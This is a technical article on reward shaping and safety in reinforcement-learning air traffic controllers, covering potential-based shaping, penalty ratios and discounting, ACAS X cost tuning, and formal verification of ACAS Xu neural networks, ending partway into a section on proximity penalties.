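# Reward shaping and safety in deep reinforcement learning for air traffic control

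## Aircraft separation, learned controllers and what reward shaping changes

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them along without needless delay. Human controllers do this mostly by radioing pilots to climb, turn or change speed. Since about 2018, researchers have been trying to automate part of this job with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out instructions in a traffic simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training moves the program toward the behaviour that collects the most reward. Whoever writes the reward therefore decides, deliberately or not, how much delay or how many extra turns count as much as one breach of the separation rules.

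Reward shaping means adding terms to the reward to make learning faster. In air traffic control, a common addition is a small penalty for flying near another aircraft, which applies well before the two break a separation rule. Some added terms change which behaviour is optimal and others don't, and a little algebra is enough to tell which kind a term is.

### Three layers of protection

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, laid out three layers of "conflict management" in an operational concept for its 2003 Air Navigation Conference. One of them, strategic conflict management, happens mostly before departure and is meant to leave less for the controller on duty to sort out. It includes designing the airspace, sequencing traffic, and balancing demand against capacity, which is better known as flow management. If too many flights would enter the same airspace in the same hour,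 planners shift some of their entry times.

That controller's job is separation provision, the tactical layer, which ICAO describes as a cycle. The controller detects a conflict from current positions and predicted trajectories, works out a solution, passes it to the aircraft, and monitors whether they stay clear of each other. The new trajectory must also be free of conflicts, which is harder to achieve in dense traffic because moving an aircraft to resolve one conflict may create another.

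Collision avoidance comes last and acts only once separation has failed. On an airliner, onboard equipment warns the crew and advises a climb or descent. A companion paper, ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), stresses that this equipment is not part of separation provision. It must not depend on the components that provide separation, and designers may not count it when they calculate the level of safety required for separation provision.

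This rule matters for learned controllers because most of them belong in the tactical layer, where they have to be safe enough without the onboard collision avoidance system. A simulation that includes that system and counts only collisions would credit the controller for collisions that the system prevented. ICAO also expects correctly implemented separation not to trigger collision avoidance, so every such alert counts against the controller, even if nothing worse follows.

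Automation of the tactical layer has lagged behind that of the adjacent layers, at least for drones. In a 2025 technical memorandum, NASA describes a "separation provision" gap between drone traffic management and the detect-and-avoid technology that drones use to stay clear of nearby traffic. It proposes performance requirements under which an operator could use automated conflict management as the sole means of separation.

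### Conflict, loss of separation and near mid-air collision

A separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. In en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, the minimums are typically 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft only have to meet one of them, so one may pass directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart. A breach occurs only when both distances are too small, so the protected space around each aircraft is in effect a flat cylinder.

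A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, whereas a loss of separation is an actual breach. The literature does not always make this distinction. ICAO's definition of conflict covers situations in which the minima "may be compromised", while *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution* (2022), a survey of learned controllers, uses the word for the breach itself. A "conflict rate" of 2% can therefore refer to actual breaches or to predicted ones that the controller then prevented.

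A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer encounter than a loss of separation. Researchers often define it as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Those distances are about one-sixtieth of the lateral separation minimum of five nautical miles and one-tenth of the vertical minimum of 1,000 feet. A controller could therefore have no NMACs and still lose separation every day.

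Controllers also work to a stricter standard than current distance. Ensured separation is separation that will hold even if the controller issues no further instruction. Two aircraft at the same level, 8 nautical miles apart and flying head-on at 480 knots each, are legally separated, but they close at 16 nautical miles a minute and will lose legal separation in about eleven seconds. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart on parallel tracks can stay legally separated for an hour. A reward based only on current distance would rate the parallel pair as less safe.

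Besides keeping aircraft safe, a learned controller would have to match the working habits of human controllers described in the 2022 review. Controllers try to solve a conflict without creating another, use as few instructions as possible, and choose the solution that disturbs the sector least and needs the least monitoring afterwards. They prefer to change an aircraft's altitude and leave speed changes for last, because an aircraft at cruising altitude can't speed up or slow down much. For a learned controller to have these preferences, they must all be part of the same reward as the separation rule.

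### Reinforcement learning in brief

The mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. For a separation problem, the state might list the position, altitude, heading and speed of every aircraft in a sector, and an action might be "descend 1,000 feet" or "do nothing". The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, so they can account for wind and slow pilot responses. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything relevant to what happens next.

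A policy is the rule that maps the observed traffic to an instruction. One run of the simulator, from the first aircraft until the traffic has gone or something stops the clock, is an episode. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for slightly less with each step of delay. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Learning algorithms usually keep running estimates, called values, of the return that will follow from a given state or from a given action in that state.

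The values for a small puzzle fit in a table. Air traffic has too many possible states for that, so deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs action probabilities, values, or both. The network usually generalises well to traffic it was not trained on, but sometimes it generalises badly.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains two networks together (or one network with two outputs). The actor chooses the instructions and the critic estimates the return. After a batch of simulated traffic, the algorithm makes actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate more probable and the others less probable. It computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from moving that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This keeps changes to the policy small, so that one lucky batch doesn't ruin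 a policy that worked.

Soft actor-critic also has an actor and a critic, but it learns from stored experience as well as new runs, so it needs fewer simulated flights. It adds a bonus to the return for entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is. This bonus keeps the policy trying other actions instead of settling early on the first one that works.

### Shaping and the potential function

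The simplest reward for separation is an event penalty, which gives a negative value when a loss of separation occurs and zero otherwise. It matches the separation rule exactly, but agents learn slowly from it because almost every step returns zero and the instruction that caused a penalty may have come several minutes earlier. Of the nineteen systems that the 2022 review tabulates, ten apply the separation term only at the end of an episode, and nine apply it at every step.

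Extra rewards can go badly wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard example, from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in which an agent was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without needing to reach the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and identified the form that avoids them. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential. Think of it as a rough score of how good the state is. When the process moves from state s to state s′, add

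F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The learner then trains on R + F instead of R. It gains reward when the score improves and loses reward when the score gets worse, so a bicycle that rides in a circle loses on one part of the circle what it gained on the other.

The proof is short. Over two steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Over N steps every intermediate term cancels in the same way, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other, and what remains is

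γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the process runs forever and Φ is bounded, the term with γᴺ shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states explicitly that this ordering holds even when the potential is incorrect. In theory, a poor Φ only wastes training time.

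Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If a designer wants a guarantee that holds whatever the environment's dynamics and rewards happen to be, a shaping term of this kind is the only one that provides it, apart from rescaling the whole reward. (A different form can still be harmless in a particular environment. Somebody has to show that it is.)

Air traffic simulations end, however, and the state in which an episode stops depends on the policy, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the ranking of policies. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. From one state, a first action ends the episode with reward 0 and a second ends it with reward 100. If the first ending has potential 1,000, the second has potential 10 and the starting state has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first action then has the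 higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use does.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, even when it ends for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Reward shaping can rank an unsafe policy above a safe one if the potential is not set to zero when an episode ends. Suppose the potential is twice the fraction of the route flown, a loss of separation gives a reward of −1, the simulator stops at a loss of separation or a time limit, and there is no discounting. A cautious policy that keeps its aircraft clear of traffic and has flown 30% of the route when time runs out scores 0.6. A reckless policy that flies straight on and loses separation at 90% of the route scores higher, at 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Setting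 the potential to zero at both kinds of stop, which can take one line of code, changes the scores to 0 and −1, the same as under the base reward alone.

### A crossing example

Two aircraft at the same level approach a crossing point. The designer charges 1 for each step in which they are closer than 5 nautical miles. To guide learning, the designer also charges 0.05 for each step in which they are legal but closer than 10, a proximity penalty. (The numbers are invented, though several published controllers pair a penalty of 1 for a loss with small ones inside a wider radius.)

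Suppose the controller can either slow one aircraft to pass behind the other or leave both alone. If it slows one, the speed changes gradually, so the pair spends 25 steps between 5 and 10 miles apart but never violates the minimum separation. If it leaves both alone, they come closer than the minimum for one step.

The legal course costs 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. The violation costs 1. Maximising return means choosing the violation.

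In practice the direct course would also spend some time in the band, and each step there adds a penalty of 0.05. With four such steps its total penalty is 1.20, still below the legal course's 1.25, and with five the two courses tie. Discounting does not make the legal course preferable either. At γ = 0.99 its 25 penalties, discounted from the first, total about 1.11, while the penalty for a loss of separation is 1 if it happens on the first step and less if it happens later. The learning algorithm is correctly optimizing a badly designed reward.

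The proximity penalty can be replaced with shaping based on a potential Φ, which is −0.5 whenever the aircraft are within 10 miles of each other and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. The penalty of 1 for a loss of separation stays. Ignoring discounting for now, the shaping reward is −0.5 when the aircraft come within 10 miles, 0 while they stay there, and +0.5 when they move apart again. The controller still receives an immediate penalty for the approach, as the designer wanted, but the shaping rewards sum to zero however long the aircraft stay close.

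| Course | Return with 0.05 charged per close step | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 25 close but legal steps | −1.25 | 0 |
| One-step loss of separation | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With γ = 0.99, entering the circle gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.495. Each further step inside gives −0.495 + 0.5 = +0.005, a small reward for loitering near another aircraft. Leaving gives +0.5, but this comes 25 steps later and is discounted to 0.389. For the legal course, the entry contributes −0.495, the 24 further steps inside contribute 0.106 after discounting, and the exit contributes 0.389, which sum to zero. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. Individual steps can earn some, but the loop as a whole cannot produce a net gain.

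Close but legal flight now carries no penalty, which is a drawback because the wind forecast may be wrong, a pilot may be slow to turn, and a human controller has to keep watching the pair. If closeness is bad in itself, the base reward should include a penalty for it. The designer has to choose the size of that penalty carefully, because no theorem determines it.

A larger event penalty would also have removed the reversal. At γ = 0.99, per-step penalties of 0.05 add up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 after discounting, so an event penalty above 5 makes an immediate loss of separation worse than any stretch of legal flight. If the loss comes later but the per-step penalties start now, the event penalty must be larger because it is discounted. For a loss 100 steps away, it must exceed about 13.7 to cover the worst case. This fix is usable, but someone has to recalculate the threshold whenever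 the step length, the discount factor or the width of the band changes.

### The price of a loss of separation

The same bookkeeping shows what any reward of this kind implies about risk. Let a manoeuvre cost c now, in extra distance or workload or whatever else the reward charges for, and let a loss of separation cost C once, when it happens. Write pₖ for the probability that the loss occurs k steps ahead. The discounted probability of a loss is

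P = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …

Doing nothing has an expected cost of C × P(without). The manoeuvre has an expected cost of c + C × P(with), because some risk may remain. With everything else equal, the manoeuvre pays only if

P(without) − P(with) > c/C.

The penalty ratio C/c determines how much risk the controller accepts. At a ratio of 100, a manoeuvre is worth making only if it reduces the discounted probability of a loss by more than one percentage point. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is ten points, so a controller trained to perfection on that reward will not manoeuvre to avoid a 9% risk. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy.

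The *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution* holds that safety has the highest priority in these rewards and that no other term can influence it. That is reasonable as a statement of intent, but adding the terms together does not guarantee it. Enough small penalties will outweigh any finite penalty for a loss of separation, so safety's priority depends on whether the sector can ever produce that many.

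Discounting raises the threshold for making a manoeuvre. With 6-second steps, ten minutes is 100 steps, so at a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of separation ten minutes ahead keeps only about 37% of its weight (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At a penalty ratio of 100, a manoeuvre made now must therefore cut the probability of that loss by 2.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 1 point without discounting.

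| Time until the loss | Weight left at γ = 0.99, 6-second steps | Cut in probability needed at a penalty ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 82% | 1.2 points |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 2.7 points |
| 20 minutes | 13% | 7.5 points |

Discounting also affects when the agent acts. Delaying a manoeuvre by ten minutes discounts the manoeuvre's own penalty to 37%. If acting late works just as well, acting early gives a higher return only when the late manoeuvre's penalty would be more than 2.7 times as large. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore favours waiting, whereas human controllers tend to settle a problem early so that they can stop watching it, which is what "ensured separation" means.

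Raising γ to 0.999 leaves a loss of separation ten minutes ahead with 90% of its weight, but it makes learning harder because the estimates then have to add up consequences over roughly a thousand steps instead of a hundred. The effect of γ also depends on the step length. With one-second steps, a γ of 0.99 leaves a loss ten minutes ahead with a quarter of one per cent of its weight, so the controller almost ignores it.

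### What the shaping theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the base reward, even if that reward is badly designed. In the crossing example, the 0.05 could instead be a per-step penalty for delay, which the designer does want to minimise. Passing behind would then add 25 steps of delay, for a penalty of 1.25, while the penalty for the violation would still be 1. The violation would score higher under the base reward itself, and any correctly applied potential would preserve that ordering. The theorem guarantees that shaping adds no new error, but a designer who has set the wrong penalty for a loss of separation needs to change the ratio between that penalty and the one for delay.

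The guarantee applies to the decision problem, not to the training of a network. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by return, so the shaped return still favours the better of two mediocre policies, but this doesn't determine which policy training will reach. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, measurably improved learning in deep networks by adding a constant to the potential. In theory, the constant shifts every return equally and should have no effect. A likely reason for the improvement is that, in the simple tabular case, shaping amounts to choosing the learner's starting estimates, and a network's starting estimates affect what it tries first. An unchanged optimal policy is therefore little assurance about the policy that a finite training run produces.

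Soft actor-critic's entropy bonus is an extra reward that is not potential-based, and PPO commonly includes an entropy term too. Both terms change which policy is optimal, favouring more random behaviour. The rule that only ratios matter also no longer holds, because multiplying every penalty by ten without changing the entropy weight shifts the balance between safety and randomness.

Rare events cause a more basic difficulty. If a designer wants the controller to order a manoeuvre whenever it reduces the probability of a loss of separation by at least 1 in 100,000, then without discounting, the penalty for a loss must be 100,000 times the penalty for a manoeuvre. In the situations that matter, the larger penalty occurs about once in 100,000 tries, so the network has to estimate its average from samples that are almost all zero. Lowering the ratio makes the estimate more stable, but the controller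 then manoeuvres only for larger reductions in risk. A shaping potential that falls as aircraft converge can steer exploration toward the right behaviour, but it cannot supply the missing examples of losses that the network needs to learn their true probability.

Finally, the standard theorem assumes that the state contains everything relevant and that there is only one learner. Radar does not show a pilot's intentions or the wind twenty miles ahead, and a potential function can use only what the state includes. When several aircraft learn at once, the corresponding guarantee applies to equilibria among them, and an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for all of them.

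## ACAS X: a collision avoidance system computed from costs and accepted for use

ACAS X, a new generation of airborne collision avoidance system, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses these instructions by minimising a written list of costs, and aviation has already accepted it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the MITRE Corporation and others, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *ACAS X*. It is a precedent for how a learned separation controller might be specified and approved, though it does a different job. It belongs to the last of ICAO's three layers and acts on board after the controller's separation has failed.

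ACAS X also differs from deep reinforcement learning in its method. In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial what its instructions lead to. The designers of ACAS X instead wrote down the probabilities of what aircraft and pilots would do next. A computer then used dynamic programming to calculate the advisory with the lowest expected cost in each of several million situations. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, loosely calls this machine learning.

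### The rules it was built to replace

Regulators require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It extends both flight paths in a straight line, checks whether the aircraft will soon be too close, and looks for the mildest climb or descent that keeps them far enough apart. Aircraft don't always fly in straight lines and pilots don't always respond when expected, so engineers added many hand-written rules to handle the exceptions. These rules interact, and changing them is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

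The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed the weakness of assuming that pilots comply. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, because a controller had told them to, and hit the other aircraft, whose pilots were obeying TCAS. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but such a rule does little to prevent accidents that nobody has foreseen.

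### From a probability model to a table

The fullest public account of the method is Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. Their simplest version describes an encounter with five variables:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the equipped aircraft
- the equipped aircraft's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
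- the time until the two are closest horizontally, up to 40 seconds
- the advisory on display and how long the pilot will take to respond to it

They discretize each of the first three variables into 21 values and the time into 41. With the 23 values of the advisory variable, this gives 8.7 million states.

The system can issue no advisory, or it can advise a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. Once it has issued an advisory, it can strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse its direction or end it. In the simplest version, pilots respond exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a change. When an aircraft is not following an advisory, its vertical acceleration varies randomly each second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared.

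The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. At that moment the cost of each state is known: it is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, which counts as an NMAC in this head-on model, and 0 otherwise. One second earlier, the cost of an advisory is its own immediate cost plus the average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. With k seconds left, the lowest expected cost from state s is

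Jₖ(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) Jₖ₋₁(s′)],

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, T is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Repeating this step 40 times fills the table. It took less than a minute on one processor core in 2011 and produced a file of 263 megabytes.

Because the calculation uses the model's probabilities directly, it avoids the rare-event problem of learning from samples. If a particular delay causes a collision one time in 100,000, every pass weights that collision by its modelled probability. The calculation also visits every state, so it needs no shaping terms to guide exploration. However, each added variable multiplies the size of the table. For three-dimensional encounters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had to calculate the vertical and horizontal motion separately and combine the results in flight, which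 needed 500 megabytes instead of more than a terabyte.

In flight, the equipment measures the intruder's position once a second. The measurements are noisy, with a typical bearing error of about 10 degrees for TCAS-style sensors, so the system keeps a set of possible states with a weight for each. It looks up the cost of each advisory in each state, averages the costs by weight, and issues the advisory with the lowest average. This approximation assumes that the uncertainty will vanish a second later, which is reasonable here because the choice of advisory has little effect on what the sensors can measure.

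In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. The system advised a descent. The difference in expected cost between a descent and no advisory was a thousandth of the cost of a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. If two aircraft are almost level with each other, the system may wait before alerting, because an early advisory could be wrong and need a reversal, and a few more seconds will show which aircraft is likely to end up higher. Nobody had to write a rule for this delay, because the expected cost of not alerting already includes the option of alerting later.

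Another feature came from a simplification in the pilot model. The simplest version of the system never issues a first alert in the last five seconds before closest approach, because it assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to react, so the alert would incur a cost without changing the outcome. Real pilots sometimes react faster. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos replaced the fixed delay with a one-in-six chance of responding each second, which keeps the average delay at five seconds but gives a late alert some value. The costs were reasonable in both versions, and changing the penalty for an NMAC would not have restored the late alerts.

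### What the costs trade

The 2011 prototype used these costs:

| Event | Cost | Number that add up to one NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 | 100 |
| Reversal | 0.01 | 100 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | about 111 |
| One second without an alert | −0.0001 | 10,000 |

The last line is a small reward that encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos in effect call the numbers "somewhat arbitrary". They gave alerts a low cost compared with an NMAC, and gave strengthening an advisory a slightly lower cost than reversing it because strengthening is a less severe manoeuvre.

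This version has no discounting, so the ratio of 100 means that an alert must lower the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. A 20-second alert also forgoes 0.002 in rewards for silence, which raises the threshold to 1.2 points. Suppose the chance of an NMAC is 3% with silence and 0.5% with a descent. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.03 and the 20-second descent 0.017, so the system alerts. If the chances are 1.5% and 0.5%, silence has the lower expected cost, 0.015, so the system stays silent even though the risk is three times as high as with a descent.

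The designers chose the ratio between the costs of an NMAC and an alert by simulation, rather than by judging how many needless alerts a collision is worth. They varied the cost of an alert from 0 to 1, simulated each resulting table, and plotted safety against the alert rate. From that plot, a designer can find the alert cost that meets the safety level regulators require with the fewest alerts. For the three-dimensional version, they cut the cost of an alert to 0.001, which made an NMAC 1,000 times as costly as an alert. In a million simulated encounters, that version had 2 NMACs and about 540,000 alerts, compared with 101 NMACs and 995,000 alerts for TCAS.

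Those simulations used the same kind of random motion as the optimisation, which favours the optimised system. A harder test uses an encounter model built separately from radar recordings. Such models are necessary because mid-air collisions are so rare. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) put the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. Early encounter models were based on a couple of thousand recorded encounters, while a later one used 427,367, according to a history by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008). For its US model, Lincoln Laboratory used nine months of radar data to estimate how sixteen variables, such as airspace class, airspeed and acceleration, occur together. The model generates new encounters with the same statistics.

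The simple head-on version of the prototype gave the following results on this model. The "robust" tables came from assuming the worst of three levels of random motion at each step of the calculation.

| System | Cost of an alert | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none | 113 | 92.9% |
| Optimised table | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Robust table | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
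| Robust table | 0.10 | 29.0 | 83.1% |

The alert rates are high because most of the encounters are dangerous. Raising the penalty for alerts tenfold removed about one alert in seven and multiplied the NMACs by almost ten. The table still had only about a quarter as many NMACs as TCAS. So the penalty ratio matters a great deal, but much of the gain over TCAS comes from planning with probabilities instead of projecting straight-line paths.

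The table also allows a check that most learned controllers don't. With the policy fixed, the same backward calculation found the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimate that simulating each state separately would take 17 years at a minute per state. The result covers every state in the model but depends on the model being right. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, also applied probabilistic verification to ACAS X and found shortcomings in the off-the-shelf analysis tools.

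### Retuning the costs

To be accepted, ACAS X had to keep the rate of NMACs low, give advisories that pilots trusted, and avoid disrupting normal traffic. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of tuning in which the team produced nine versions of the table. For each version, the team simulated millions of encounters, replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy terminal areas, examined hundreds of cases by hand, and changed the costs that seemed to cause bad behaviour. They also tested some of the logic in a flight simulator.

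The first version was safer than TCAS and alerted less often, but it was unacceptable because it reversed its advisories, contradicting its earlier orders to the crew, nearly five times as often. In one encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the problem.

The costs explain how this can happen. Under the 2011 costs, ten reversals add 0.1 to the total, so they are justified if together they lower the chance of an NMAC by more than ten percentage points. The optimiser may favour each reversal when the model assumes that a pilot will follow the next order as willingly as the last. The model had no variable for a crew's loss of confidence.

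The team raised the cost of a reversal and prohibited any further reversal in the same encounter by giving it an infinite cost. Taken literally, this means the system would not reverse a second time even if an NMAC were certain otherwise, so the designers were relying on such situations being very rare or on a second reversal being useless in them. They couldn't have prohibited NMACs in the same way. The system can always avoid a reversal, but almost every advisory leaves some chance of an NMAC. If an NMAC had infinite cost, all those advisories would have infinite cost too, and the calculation could not rank them.

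The first three versions of ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents that took aircraft off their intended paths. To reduce these disruptions, the team raised the overall cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the gap between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many climbs and descents with advice to level off or to keep the present vertical speed within limits, which the pilots often intended to do anyway.

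| Measure, compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | nearly 5 times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | more | 28% fewer |
| All alerts | fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |

(Where the table gives two figures, the paper contains both.) The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, which is 59% lower than the 3.60% for TCAS. Each system induced roughly half of its remaining NMACs by putting an aircraft on a collision course that the aircraft would otherwise have avoided.

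Strengthened advisories rose by 6% because the new costs favoured starting with the gentlest advisory that seemed safe. TCAS tends to begin with a forceful advisory and relax it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent advisory to a level-off more than 9,200 times, while ACAS X did so 14 times.

The safety result is stronger evidence than the alert reductions. The recorded encounters came from a programme that monitored TCAS, and Kochenderfer and colleagues describe them as encounters that had produced TCAS alerts. Replaying them shows which of those alerts ACAS X would have avoided, but not how often it would alert when TCAS did not, so the comparison is biased in favour of ACAS X. Models of particular procedures provide some of the missing evidence.

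An earlier version of ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Two aircraft descending side by side toward neighbouring runways are close, but their pilots intend to stay apart, and the model could not represent that intention. Raising the cost of an alert everywhere would have reduced protection in other encounters, so the developers made a separate table, ACAS Xo. Pilots use it for a selected aircraft during such an approach, while the general table covers all other aircraft.

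### Standards and service

The FAA planned a first flight test for August 2013, with formal standards work due to begin two months later. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, worked on the standards with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In 2018 RTCA published DO-385, the standard for Xo and for ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners. It published DO-386 for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, in 2020, and DO-396 for the small-drone version in 2022.

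Manufacturers receive a finished table and write comparatively little code around it. Nothing in the equipment learns or re-optimises during flight. This helps explain why the system was accepted, since engineers could spend years testing the same table that airlines would later use. Engineers can change the costs and compute a new table in a future revision, but they need to test again because a small change in one cost can alter advisories throughout the airspace.

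Publishing a standard does not oblige airlines to remove TCAS. It is unclear how many airliners had switched to ACAS Xa by 2026, so its acceptance is better documented than its use in service. The evidence for the safety figures still comes mostly from simulations and replayed traffic, with flight tests checking that the equipment behaves as the simulations predict.

### ACAS Xu and the neural network version

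ACAS Xu can advise a drone to turn as well as climb or descend, and the extra variables make its tables large, about 5 gigabytes in the standardised system. While ACAS Xu was still a prototype, researchers looked for a smaller representation that would fit on limited hardware. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) used supervised learning to train neural networks to output the costs stored for each state in a table of turn advisories.

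The system chooses the advisory with the lowest cost, so even a small error in the costs can change its choice. In the earlier example, the cost of advising a descent was only 0.001 lower than the cost of giving no advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore used a training loss that penalised errors more heavily when they could change which advisory ranked first. The prototype that researchers later studied has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until vertical separation is lost. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes, compared with over 2 gigabytes for the prototype's table.

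A network can't be checked entry by entry like a table, because it gives an output for every point in a continuous space, including points between its training examples. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove statements about all the points in a region at once. The method relies on the networks' units being simple: each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Knowing which units are "on" reduces the network to a set of linear equations. But each prototype network has 300 such units, so there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check.

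Reluplex avoids going through most of them. It writes the network and the opposite of the desired property as a set of constraints, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. During the search it lets some units temporarily break their on-off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

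Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching within a specified region. Other properties failed, including one requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, for which 35 of the 36 networks tested had a counterexample. The search ran out of time on another property, that a network should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) later reported a method that was about 200 times faster on average. It computes bounds on the output over an input region and splits the region where the bounds are too loose.

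These faster proofs still cover only one advisory at one instant, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories. An advisory turns the aircraft, the turn changes the input, and a different network may supply the next advisory. Each advisory could look sensible by itself while two of them alternate and leave the drone on a collision course.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole sequence by working backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate and exact responses, and an intruder that flew straight, they found collisions that the original networks failed to avoid.

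Their finding applies to the early prototype networks. The standardised ACAS Xu uses lookup tables, and counterexamples found in a compressed copy do not show that the tables have the same fault. A learned separation controller offers less reassurance, because a network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no table of optimal costs against which engineers could check its advisories.

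## Penalties for distance in en-route sectors and air-taxi corridors

Designers of a learned separation controller must specify everything they want from it through its reward. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019) presented an early controller of this kind for an en-route sector. Its reward combines a penalty for each loss of separation with a proximity penalty that depends on the distance to the nearest aircraft. Controllers published as late as 2026 still use this form, with seemingly small modifications that change the trade-offs the controller makes.

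### One network in every aircraft

Brittain and Wei treated each aircraft as a separate agent. All the aircraft run copies of one network, which is trained on their combined experience. Each copy receives data on its own aircraft and the three closest relevant ones, excluding those that have already passed the crossing. Every 12 seconds it chooses the minimum cruising speed, the maximum, or the current speed. It cannot turn the aircraft or change its altitude, so it relies entirely on speed instructions, which human controllers prefer to use last.

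With d as the distance to the nearest aircraft in nautical miles, the reward at each step is

- −1 if d is below 3
- −0.1 + 0.005d if d is at least 3 but below 10
- 0 if d is 10 or more.

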